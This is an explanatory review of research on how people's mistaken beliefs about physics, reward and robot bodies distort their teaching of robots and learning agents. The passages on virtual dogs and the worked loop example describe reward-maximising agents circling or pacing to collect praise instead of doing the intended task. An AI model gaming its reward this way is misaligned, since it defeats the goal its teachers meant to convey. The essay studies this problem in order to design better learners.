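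The same thing could happen at the cliff edge from the earlier example. Suppose the robot's wheel always passes exactly 3 centimetres from the edge, so it never falls, but the teacher's view of its position has a typical error of 2 centimetres. If the teacher allows for that error, the wheel goes over the edge in about 7% of imagined crossings. In the earlier example, the teacher chose the long path if they believed the risk was above 3.7%, so they would choose it here too. The teacher and the learner both have the physics right, but the learner wrongly assumes that the teacher can see exactly where the wheel is. Repeating the choice won't help, because the edge is only on one side, so errors away from it don't cancel errors towards it.

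Battaglia and colleagues estimate that people run only about three to seven simulations for each judgement. If the true risk of a fall were 7%, a person who ran five simulations would see no fall about 70% of the time and would otherwise put the risk at 20% or more. A teacher who judged risk this way would seem inconsistent to a learner, usually taking the short path but sometimes avoiding it.

Uncertain inputs can't explain every bias in people's predictions. In Smith and Edward Vul's *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* (2013), 52 students played a game like Pong in which the ball disappeared partway across the screen and they had to place a paddle where it would arrive. Their guesses were biased towards the middle of the screen. The average guess was 24% of the way from the true position to the centre when the ball's hidden path was short and had no bounces, and 84% when the path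 was long and had two bounces.

No realistic amount of noise in the simulation reproduced this lean. Smith and Vul had to add a prior expectation that balls end up near the middle, and to combine it with the simulation according to how uncertain each was:

shift towards the centre = σ_sim² / (σ_sim² + σ_prior²)

σ_sim is the spread of the simulated end points, and σ_prior is the spread of end points that the player expects before seeing the ball move. If the two are equal, the guess lands halfway to the centre. A shift of 84% would mean that the simulated end points were about 2.3 times as spread out as the prior. Leaning on a prior is sensible when a prediction is shaky, but it makes the error systematic. The players saw the result of every one of their 648 attempts, and their guesses leaned towards the centre as much at the end as at the beginning.

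The game also bears on the matched-dynamics assumption. The ball moved in straight lines and bounced perfectly, so there was only one possible next state. Yet the model fitted people's guesses much better when its simulated ball wobbled along its path and bounced at slightly unpredictable angles. So even on this favourable account of human intuition, the T in people's heads is noisier than the true one.

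### Drawing a path and catching a ball

The noisy Newton account holds that people simulate physics roughly correctly, so it has to explain why they draw objects' paths so badly. Smith argues that drawing and acting use different knowledge. Before the 32 students drew their pendulum paths, they played two games with the same pendulum on a screen. In one, they moved a bucket to catch the ball after the string was cut. In the other, they chose when to cut the string so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. The ball was hidden while it fell.

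The average bucket positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the predictions of a noisy Newtonian model. The model fitted 28 of the 32 students better than any of three wrong rules, such as "it drops straight down". For each of the other four, a wrong rule fitted better, but none of them had drawn paths that followed that rule. A later version of the study, *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, concludes that people have several systems of physical knowledge, some more accurate than others, and that the task determines which one they use.

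*The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* similarly reports that people did better when they had to catch a real ball coming out of a curved tube than when they had to predict its path.

By 2024 some psychologists considered the question largely settled. The review *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* argues that the classic errors either result from the demands of the experiments or are compatible with acting effectively, and that people's predictions are nearly optimal for most purposes. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) is more cautious. It notes that simplified simulations can reproduce people's errors, but that people may be using general rules instead of simulating.

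### A conjunction fallacy in physics

The Linda problem from Kahneman and Tversky's programme shows the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make the same error when they predict motion. Its experiments are hard to reconcile with simulation, at least in its simple form.

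Sixty people watched short clips in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass and, in a separate viewing of the same scene, the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would end up on the grass. As in the Linda problem, the second chance can't be higher than the first. Yet the average estimates were 37% for the sphere ending up on the grass and 45% for both events together.

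People who answered by simulating the scene many times and counting the outcomes would not make this error, even if their physics were wrong. If the sphere is hit and lands on the grass in 45 of 100 imagined runs, it lands on the grass in at least 45. The wording of the question did not cause the error. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues tested three versions on 180 more people, including one that asked how likely it was that "both will happen", and found the same gap of about 7 points. A third experiment found gaps of 4 to 10 points in other scenes, one of which was a still picture of a tower. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new tasks but not others.

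The result resembles that of the Linda problem, but the cause may be different. A sphere on the grass isn't an obvious stereotype, so representativeness doesn't explain much here. In follow-up work, people who made large errors on Linda problems also tended to make large errors on dice problems, but not on physical ones.

Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people do simulate the scene, but save effort by simulating only the parts that seem relevant. When a question mentions only the sphere, people may leave out the cannonball, and in their simulation the sphere simply falls into the hole. Mentioning the cannonball brings it into the simulation, and the sphere then seems more likely to end up on the grass.

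If Bass and colleagues are right, a robot's question can change the teacher's prediction. A teacher may imagine only the hand and the cup when asked how likely an arm is to drop the cup. If the question is instead how likely the arm is to clip the shelf and drop the cup, the teacher also has to imagine the shelf, and may give a higher number even though this event is less likely. A method that used both answers as probabilities would be relying on contradictory beliefs.

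### What changes at the controls

None of these people was teaching a robot, so the experiments can only suggest where a robot's teachers will go wrong. *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics* (diSessa, 1982) describes the nearest case, a computer game in which students gave commands to a simulated object, the "dynaturtle", that obeyed Newton's laws. Under those laws, a push adds to the motion an object already has. If the object is drifting right and gets an equally strong push upwards, it moves diagonally. Someone who believes things go where you push them would expect it to go straight up.

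A drone without automatic braking drifts in the same way. Many other machines have controllers that stop them as soon as the operator lets go of the stick. The belief that motion dies away when the pushing stops is accurate enough for those machines, but an operator who switches from one of them to a machine that drifts may still rely on it.

Delay causes a different error. Suppose a drone approaches a landing mark at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake, but each command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive. An operator who knows about the braking distance but not the delay will stop the drone 0.6 metres past the mark every time. A learner that assumes the operator knew about the delay will infer that the operator wanted the drone to stop there.

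Operators who see where the drone stops can brake earlier on the next attempt, so this kind of error may fade within a few landings. The accuracy of Smith's students at catching offers only limited reassurance, because the ball fell under ordinary gravity, which they had known all their lives, and no operator has that much practice with a delayed drone.

Teachers who don't steer the robot at all get less feedback about how it moves. Dragging a robot's planned path across a screen is more like drawing the pendulum ball's path than catching the ball. The picture stays still, the teacher feels no resistance, and they may not find out how the real arm would have moved.

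## Observations of people training agents with praise and punishment

People who train an agent with praise and scolding need a belief about how it uses that feedback, just as people who steer a drone need a belief about how it moves. In several experiments, researchers gave people little more than a reward control and recorded how they used it. Most people used reward to communicate with the agent, whereas standard learning algorithms treat it as a quantity to maximize.

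### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and could move around the kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

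Participants could drag the mouse at any moment to send Sophie a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. They could not tell Sophie what to do. Not all participants were beginners; on average, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, with a wide spread.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state and updates it after every step. The algorithm always applies a reward to what Sophie has just done. The instructions described the messages as feedback, yet many participants used them to point out what Sophie should do next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of her, though she had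 done nothing with it to deserve praise. The interface may have encouraged this, because the instructions compared clicking on an object to saying "this is what I'm talking about".

Such a message can teach the opposite of what the teacher means. Suppose Sophie wrongly puts the empty bowl back on the shelf, and the teacher clicks on it and sends +1, meaning "pick that up again". The algorithm credits the reward to putting the bowl down. Each update moved Sophie's estimate 30% of the way towards the new evidence, so if all her estimates were still zero, the estimated value of that action would rise to 0.3. The next time she held the bowl there, she would be more likely to put it down again.

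In a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed Sophie so that people could guide her next action separately from rewarding her last one. In a second user study, her learning improved significantly on several measures. People's hints about what to do next had been useful, but the original algorithm could not use them.

Participants also gave far more reward than punishment. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive, and most people already leaned this way in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to punishment, people may have concluded that it was ignoring them and stopped punishing it. If so, they came to distrust punishment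 on poor evidence, much as the flight instructors came to distrust praise.

Some of their beliefs did become more accurate with practice. Many people tried object-specific rewards but stopped when they noticed that these worked no differently from ordinary ones. They were right, because the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked. Many also described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. Q-learning does look like this from outside, because its gains often show only after a restart. People gave more feedback as they realised it was working, but Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, so they gave less when it would have helped more. All but one of the 18 still taught her the task.

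### Praise as a comment

The hints about the bowl suggest that people saw reward as a kind of message. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this against the alternative that people use reward as an incentive. A learner that responds to incentives tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the learner instead treats reward as a message, it takes praise to mean "that was correct" and tries to work out what behaviour the teacher has in mind. The same feedback teaches both learners to press a lever once, but it teaches them different behaviour when they can walk in a circle.

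The experiment used a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. The dog started at the bottom left and was supposed to follow a path up and across to a house at the top right, without entering a garden. After each move, people responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog.

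The trainers' feedback, scored from −1 to +1 per move, totaled +1.20 on average for a six-step circuit that followed the path and returned through the garden to the start. A dog that wanted treats would therefore benefit from repeating the circuit.

The teachers seem to have known that dogs would like this feedback. In their fuller 2019 report, Ho and colleagues say they asked the same people whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of scolding and praise to nothing. According to their answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one circuit that a dog would enjoy repeating. The kind of reward made little difference. Of 40 people whose scale included only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, 36 created such a circuit, as did 35 of 40 whose scale included only scolding and praise.

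The trainers did not all mean the same thing by their feedback, though. One group of 15 praised moves along the correct route and punished the rest. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they had probably not misunderstood it. They may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" first. With that feedback, a dog that seeks reward can keep collecting it by pacing back and forth along the path, without even entering the garden.

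### A loop worked through

Suppose an agent stands next to a door and will receive a reward of 5 for going through it. It could instead walk a four-step circuit that brings it back to the same place, and the teacher's feedback on those steps is +1, +1, +1 and −1. With a discount of 0.95, each step's reward counts for 5% less than the same reward one step earlier. One lap is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² − 0.95³ = 1.995

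Each lap is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, times the lap before. Walking the circuit forever is therefore worth

1.995 / (1 − 0.95⁴) = 10.8

An agent that maximises reward will never go through the door, because circling is worth more than twice as much. Changing the order of the steps doesn't help much, since circling is still worth 9.2 if the −1 comes first. The teacher could stop the circling by offering more than 10.8 at the door, or by punishing the bad step with −2.25 instead of −1.

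Whether the agent loops also depends on how heavily it discounts future reward. With the discount of 0.75 used in Sophie's Kitchen, the same circuit would be worth only 2.8, so the agent would take the 5. Engineers have therefore avoided loops by making agents discount future reward heavily, but Ho and colleagues point out that this also prevents the agent from usefully generalising what it learns to future actions.

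The teacher probably fails to foresee the loop because they imagine a learner who treats the signals as comments. As comments, all four signals are right, because three of the steps were good and one was bad. Such a learner would stop taking the bad step, without which there is no circuit, and would have no reason to go back and earn the same praise again. To foresee the loop, the teacher would have to add up the rewards for a long stretch of behaviour that they never intended to encourage. People who understand reinforcement learning make the same mistake when they write reward functions.

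### What happens when people see the loop

Feedback on isolated moves might exaggerate the problem, since a teacher who works with one dog for longer can reduce the rewards as it improves. In a second set of experiments, participants trained a single dog that, unknown to them, followed a script. It improved over several days, performed perfectly for a while, and then walked the six-step circuit. The average total for the circuit was still +0.67 after two perfect days. After seven, it was +0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero. People reduced their rewards for correct steps but never stopped giving them. A real reward-collecting agent might not reach seven perfect days, because the early rewards could lead it to keep repeating the circuit instead.

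A third set of experiments tested this with agents that learned from the feedback. Across three studies, 540 people each trained one of six algorithms, presented as a dog or a small child. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two tried to infer the intended route. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. The agents that inferred the route usually went on to the house, but those that maximised reward often circled or paced. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to teach.

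These participants could watch their agent exploiting the praise, but they did not cut their rewards any more than people whose agent was learning well. In one of the studies, they gave slightly larger rewards to the agents that could plan ahead, which were the most capable of exploiting rewards. A simulated teacher who rewarded only the final step into the house and punished wrong moves succeeded with every algorithm, so the task was possible.

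The different adjustments required may explain why people adapted to Sophie but not to the dogs. In Sophie's Kitchen, they had to notice that one kind of click did nothing and that their feedback was having an effect. The dogs' teachers had to stop praising correct steps, which would feel like taking back something true. They may also have brought firm expectations from real dogs and children. Ho and colleagues never told participants that they were teaching a robot, so the persistence they found might be weaker with an agent that looks like a machine.

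### The same action, praised and then punished

If people use praise to comment on an agent's behaviour, they may be commenting on its progress. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain cells. A bad dog walked straight through them, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

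On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Individual responses varied widely, but whether people typically gave the same step positive or negative feedback depended on what the dog had done before.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls feedback of this kind policy-dependent. A quantity called the advantage describes it well:

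A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its value minus the value of what the agent would normally do. Suppose a dog can take three routes worth 2, 6 and 10, and the route worth 6 is a detour. If the dog always takes the worst route, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, so it earns praise. If the dog has mastered the best route, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, so it earns a scolding. Once the dog always takes the best route, that route has an advantage of zero, which would explain why many teachers gradually stop praising a trained learner.

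An algorithm that assumes feedback depends only on the action can badly misinterpret such a teacher's feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that estimates how much reward people give each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that the system added together. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The praise made the robot drive forward, because one reward was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered the estimate for staying still below the estimate for driving.

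Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise strengthens the action it follows. One of the paper's authors used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, so the result doesn't show how well a beginner would do. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform poorly under three plausible kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

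Feedback about progress also depends on how good the teacher believes the agent is now. This belief seems to be fairly accurate, at least in simple tasks. In the scripted-dog experiments, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated at about 0.95 with its true ability. People judged its improvement since the day before less accurately, with a correlation of 0.44.

### What silence means

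A trainer may also give feedback by staying silent. A standard reinforcement learner records silence as a reward of zero, and COACH leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged when the trainer is silent. Loftin and colleagues (2016) built an algorithm called SABL to interpret silence. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL as including adjustable estimates of how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment.

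If a teacher praises 80% of correct actions, scolds 10% of mistakes, and otherwise says nothing, they are silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. A learner that initially thinks an action is equally likely to be right or wrong should therefore conclude from silence that the action was a mistake with 82% probability. If the teacher instead scolds 80% of mistakes and praises 10% of correct actions, the learner should conclude from silence that the action was correct with 82% probability.

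A learner that knows whether its teacher stays silent after good actions or after bad ones can learn even from actions that draw no response. A learner that mistakes one kind of teacher for the other will draw the wrong conclusion from most silences, and more silence will make it more confident. The same problem would arise with a chatbot if some people rated only the answers they disliked and others rated only the ones they loved.

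### What observers think is going on inside

All of these studies infer people's beliefs from how they teach. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked about those beliefs directly. They interviewed nine people who watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake. They then gave a longer questionnaire to the 34 people whose ideas for teaching the cleaning robot and the robot arm appear in *Teaching is a Process*. Participants could not intervene, so their teaching did not affect what they saw.

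The 34 observers judged the agents' progress well. They noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and that the arm later overtook it, which matched the agents' rewards. Their explanations were less reliable. Many correctly mentioned trial and error or positive and negative feedback, which is unsurprising because they had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning. But others said the cleaning robot remembered where the vases were, calculated a path to the dirt, or divided the room into four quadrants, although it used a table of values, which does none of these things. At least one interviewee inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety.

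The questions probably encouraged such answers, since the interviewer asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the questionnaire included questions about the robot's goals and knowledge. One researcher also sorted most of the answers into themes. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of explanation people give than of how firmly they believe them.

These explanations could still affect teaching. Someone who thinks the robot has learned what a vase is may scold it once for hitting one and assume that is enough. But a simple table of values has separate entries for driving into the vase from the left and from above. The scolding directly changes only one entry, so the robot may still hit the same vase from the other side.

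### Is the teacher wrong, or the algorithm?

These observations could be evidence that the teachers are sensible and the engineers have made the mistake. People have mostly taught children, other adults and pets, and a comment may be exactly the right feedback for them. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, question the common assumption in psychology that praise and blame work through the same mechanisms as other rewards. Experiments reported in *Punishment* found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without making the offender worse off to work as well as one that does make the offender worse off.

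This reading is largely right about the loops, because the feedback that trapped the reward-maximising dogs in them was good enough to teach agents that treated it as a comment on their behaviour. A designer can't make firm ground slippery to match a teacher's mistaken belief, but can make an agent interpret praise as a comment, as the teacher expects. Changing the algorithm once also seems easier than retraining every new owner.

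Treating feedback as a message doesn't fully excuse the teachers, who kept praising the circling dogs when they could see that it wasn't working. Designers also still have to work out what the message means. It might concern the agent's last action, its next one, the tile it is standing on or its progress since yesterday. An algorithm built on the wrong assumption will make systematic errors of its own.

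Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analysed a similar risk for demonstrations. A *literal* person does the task well, while a *pedagogic* person chooses the demonstration that best shows the robot what they want. In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both walk on the pavement.

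Suppose the robot starts with no opinion about whether grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it should put the probability that grass is allowed at one third, and it remains open to correction. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it should conclude that grass is certainly forbidden. If the person was really just walking home, that conclusion will be wrong in half of the cases where grass is allowed.

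Milli and Dragan proved that the second kind of mismatch is never better than the reverse. Write L and P for literal and pedagogic, with the person first and the robot second. Then the payoffs satisfy

PP ≥ PL ≥ LL ≥ LP

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who doesn't. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught (LP) therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes it is not (PL).

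They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, who either played a grid game for themselves or knew that a learner would see their moves. The literal robot did better than the pedagogic robot with the people who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it also did slightly better with the people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the people who were teaching better than the literal model did. In simulations, this much variety cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in those simulations, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

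Milli and Dragan showed that a model can predict people's actions better but still be worse for working out what they want. They suggest that it may be better to keep the robot's assumptions simple and make the robot easier to teach.

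## Observations of beginners demonstrating tasks to robots

The people in Milli and Dragan's grid game could always make the move they intended, but someone demonstrating a task on a real robot often can't. Suppose a beginner teaches an arm to carry a cup of coffee, and the cup tilts on the way. The beginner may have wanted to keep it level but lacked the skill, or had a joystick that made it nearly impossible. They may have expected the gripper to stay level by itself as the arm moved. Or they may have seen the tilt and thought it didn't matter, because they assumed the robot would know that coffee belongs in the cup.

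Only some of these teachers hold a false belief, but their recordings look the same. Most studies of beginners record what went wrong but not what the teacher expected to happen, so sorting the errors by cause takes some guesswork unless the researchers created the difficulty themselves.

### Ways to show a robot a task

In *kinesthetic teaching*, the teacher moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot records its own position. The motors support the arm's weight, so it moves easily. According to *Effectiveness of bimanual kinesthetic teaching through different controller settings*, the method is attractive because the recording already fits the robot's body and needs no translation. *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots* reports that beginners still struggle because they don't know how the robot can move, must avoid its joint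 limits, and find the work physically demanding. Guiding the arm by hand also makes it hard for teachers to tell what the robot senses. A teacher sees and feels a cup, for example, while the robot may record only where its arm is and whether the gripper is closed.

In *teleoperation*, the teacher steers the robot from a distance, for instance with a joystick or tablet. Every recorded movement is one the robot can make, but the teacher usually can't feel what the robot touches and may see the scene from an awkward angle. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) studies beginners who control multi-fingered robot hands. These hands can take so many postures that controlling them consistently takes practice.

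A teacher can also do the task with their own body while cameras or sensors record the movement. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021) found that people considered this easier than teleoperation. But the demonstration doesn't show the teacher the robot's physical limits. A person can reach around a box while turning their wrist, but a robot arm with different joints may be unable to do the same, so engineers have to pick out the feasible motions and adapt them.

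### When the teacher cannot make the movement

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied teachers who can't show what they want, such as a joystick user who can't keep a coffee cup upright. They define a person's *choice set* as the demonstrations that person is able to give. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the choice set contains everything the robot could do, so the learner compares a demonstration that spills the coffee with perfect ones that this teacher could never have given.

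The choice set enters the noisy-rational formula through the denominator:

P(ξ|r) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ')), summed over every ξ' in the choice set

ξ is a demonstration, r(ξ) is its total reward, and β is how reliably the teacher picks good options. Suppose a demonstration can spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the coffee. The learner starts with two equally likely rewards, one that falls from 0 to −1 as more coffee spills and one that rises from 0 to 1. The teacher can only manage 75% or 100%, and spills 75%. With β = 5, a learner that assumes all five outcomes were possible assigns a 92% probability to the teacher wanting to spill, which rises to over 99.9% after three such demonstrations. A learner that knows the teacher's real options assigns a 78% probability to the teacher wanting to keep the cup upright after one demonstration, and 98% after three.

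Both the teacher and the learner may be right about the dynamics here. The learner's mistake is about the teacher.

A learner can rarely know the teacher's real choice set, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer to assume too many options or too few. They analysed a teacher who always gives the best demonstration available. A candidate reward then survives only if it makes the observed demonstration the best one in the assumed set. Adding options that the teacher never had can only eliminate more candidates, possibly including the true one, so the learner may become certain of a wrong reward. Leaving out real options can only eliminate fewer candidates, and in the worst case, where the assumed set contains only the observed demonstration, every candidate survives and the learner learns nothing.

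Waiting for teachers to reveal their limits would take too long, because someone trying to keep a cup upright has little reason to flip it. If the teacher's only options are to tilt the cup or flip it, and β is 5, the chance of seeing at least one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Their algorithm instead generates alternatives to each demonstration: one with small random errors, one with fewer joystick commands, and one whose commands change less. It assumes that the teacher could have given any of these and chose not to. The researchers tested it by having 10 students use a simple joystick to control a seven-jointed arm in three tasks, each deliberately made hard to demonstrate. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also rotated it, which tilted the cup. The algorithm estimated the intended reward more accurately than the standard method, which learned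 to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. Because the researchers built in the obstacles, the cause of the errors is clear, but the study can't show how often teachers meet such obstacles elsewhere.

Beginners also differ in how well they handle ordinary controls. Scott, Peng and colleagues, in *On the Ability to Provide Demonstrations on a UAS*, had 90 untrained people use a tablet to fly a small drone through an obstacle course three times. They compared times on the second flight, after excluding outliers. People under 30 took about 24 seconds, and older people took 35. People who played more than three hours of video games a week took 24 seconds, compared with 33 for the rest. People who said that flying made them nervous took 36 seconds, compared with 28 for calmer people.

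None of these characteristics predicted collisions or other errors, so the faster pilots weren't clearly better demonstrators. Some people spent over 30 seconds trying to land in the exact centre of the landing square, which the instructions didn't require. Their slowness could reflect care as much as a lack of skill. Nervous pilots tended to edge forward and then hover for a long time, and a learner that assumed the hovering was deliberate would infer that they wanted the drone to wait there. Scott and colleagues did not train a robot on the flights, so they could not test whether it would make this mistake.

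### Misjudging how the robot will move

A teacher who can move the controls freely may still move them by the wrong amount. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) studied this with a simulated car in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*. They were trying to fix a problem with plain imitation, in which a robot that copies demonstrations eventually makes a small mistake, reaches a situation that no demonstration covered, and makes a bigger one. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act while a person shows what it should be doing instead. It works well when the corrections are flawless, but Laskey and colleagues found in 2017 that with human teachers and a neural network it could do worse than plain imitation.

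In one experiment, 34 people watched 12 recorded drives towards an orange ball and turned a steering wheel the way they thought the car should go. A path-planning program calculated the correct angle at each moment. A neural network called MIND MELD learned to predict the difference between each person's steering and the correct angle, and stored each person's habits as a short list of numbers. Its predictions improved people's steering corrections by 63%. In a trial with simulated teachers, the network had also separated those who turned too far from those who turned too little, and those who turned early from those who turned late.

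A network can only predict errors that follow a pattern, so this is good evidence that much of people's steering error is systematic. The patterns differ from person to person, so no single adjustment would fix everyone's corrections.

It is less clear why people steered too much or too little. Someone with a false internal dynamics model, who believed the car responded less to the wheel than it did, would turn the wheel too far. But the drives were recordings that did not respond to the wheel. Drivers normally judge how far to turn by watching the car respond, so even someone with accurate beliefs might steer badly without that feedback. Others may have wanted to pass obstacles at a greater distance than the program did.

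False beliefs about a robot's body are easier to spot when they stop the task. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had 16 people guide a robot arm by hand to move a carton of milk or yogurt from a box to a supermarket shelf. Fourteen had never taught a robot by demonstration. The arm could grip the carton in the box only from above, but could not place it on the shelf with that grip, so the teacher had to set it on a table and grip it again from the side. In about 5% of attempts to teach the whole task in one go, the teacher skipped this step and the attempt failed. In another 2%, the teacher put the carton at the limit of the arm's reach.

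Such errors may be rare because a teacher holding the arm soon discovers them by feeling a joint stop at its limit. A teacher who uses a joystick or records human motion may get no such warning.

### Misjudging what the robot will take from the example

Smaller errors were much more common. Ajanović and colleagues report errors in 76% of attempts to teach the restocking task in one go and 55% of attempts to teach it step by step. They grouped the errors by teaching stage, so the causes in this table are an interpretation.

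| Error | In one go | Step by step | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched other objects on the way | 18.6% | 9.1% | Lack of skill, or misjudging the arm's path |
| Moved the carton by hand, or let it fall | 16.3% | 12.1% | Clumsiness, or not realising that the robot wouldn't register the change |
| Passed close to other objects | 14.0% | 3.0% | Overestimating how exactly the robot would repeat the path |
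| Moved the arm while gripping or releasing | 7.0% | 0% | Haste, or trouble coordinating the two |
| Moved back and forth | 4.7% | 0% | Hesitation, or not realising that the robot would copy it |

A demonstration with these errors can still get the carton onto the shelf but cause problems when the robot repeats it. For example, a teacher who nudges the carton into place with a free hand fixes the problem only for that demonstration. The robot in this study could not see the carton, so the next time it would close its gripper where the carton had been after the nudge.

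In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022) studied whether beginners break a task into steps that a robot can reuse. At Georgia Tech, 28 people taught a robot arm to mix soil from pots of sand, lime and manure, and could save each step under its own name. Someone who records "two scoops of sand and one of manure" as a single movement has taught the robot little beyond that mixture. Recording each scoop separately allows other mixtures. But if one recording covers both picking up the sand and pouring it, the robot will scoop at the old spot after somebody moves the pot. To handle a moved pot, it needs separate recordings of picking up and pouring.

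The researchers measured how much this limits the robot by testing five people's demonstrations on ten tasks, seven of them new. The robot completed three tasks when the teacher had recorded whole mixtures, seven when the teacher had recorded single scoops, and all ten when the teacher had separated picking up from pouring.

Only 10 of the 28 people used any reusable steps at first. Recording the whole mixture once was reasonable, because the opening task called for the same mixture three times and the researchers had asked people to work efficiently, so the other 18 did not necessarily misunderstand the robot. The results after written instructions are better evidence of misunderstanding. Once told that the robot could not touch two objects in the same movement, 24 people divided up the task, but only 7 divided it correctly. Most often, people still put picking up and pouring into one recording.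 "Add a scoop of sand" is a single action to a person, and they may have assumed that it was a single action to the robot as well. In a follow-up with 24 people, everyone got it right only after watching an expert teach part of the same task.

Cakmak and Thomaz found a similar gap when people taught a robot a concept. On their own, people fell short of the best teaching strategy in several ways. They could teach much faster when they used that strategy, although some parts of it came more naturally than others.

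Seeing more than the robot does can also make someone a worse teacher. In *Human and Robot Perception in Large-scale Learning from Demonstration* (Crick, Osentoski and colleagues, 2011), people taught a robot over the web to find its way through a maze. Those who saw only what the robot could perceive did the task less well themselves than those who saw more, but taught the robot significantly better. A driver with a fuller view may turn because of a wall that the robot's sensors haven't detected yet, so the robot's data contain no reason for the turn. Because the study varied what the teachers saw, it gives stronger evidence of cause than a list of errors can.

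*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* describes the same problem in present-day imitation learning, where demonstrations that are consistent to the operator can be inconsistent given the policy's inputs. Suppose an operator always moves the robot's hand around a mug on the side without the handle. If the handle is on the left half the time and the robot's camera can't see it, half the recordings will pass the mug on each side, with nothing in the images to explain the difference. A policy that averages the recordings will drive the hand straight into the mug. One that can represent both routes will pick a side at random and hit the handle half the time. More recordings from the same operator won't help, however skilled the operator is.

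### When the robot fails

People may draw the wrong conclusion when a robot they have taught fails. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay programmed their robot to succeed or fail regardless of how people taught it. People whose robot failed trusted both the robot and themselves less.

*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) found that people also change how they teach in response to a robot's errors, whether they choose from fixed options or teach as they like. They tend to spend more time on a robot that makes errors and to give more detailed feedback on particular parts of its movement. This makes sense if the teaching caused the error, but in the restocking study the most common problem was a malfunctioning gripper, which occurred about 37 times per hundred attempts to teach the task in one go. A teacher who blamed the demonstration for such a failure might replace a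 good demonstration with a worse one.

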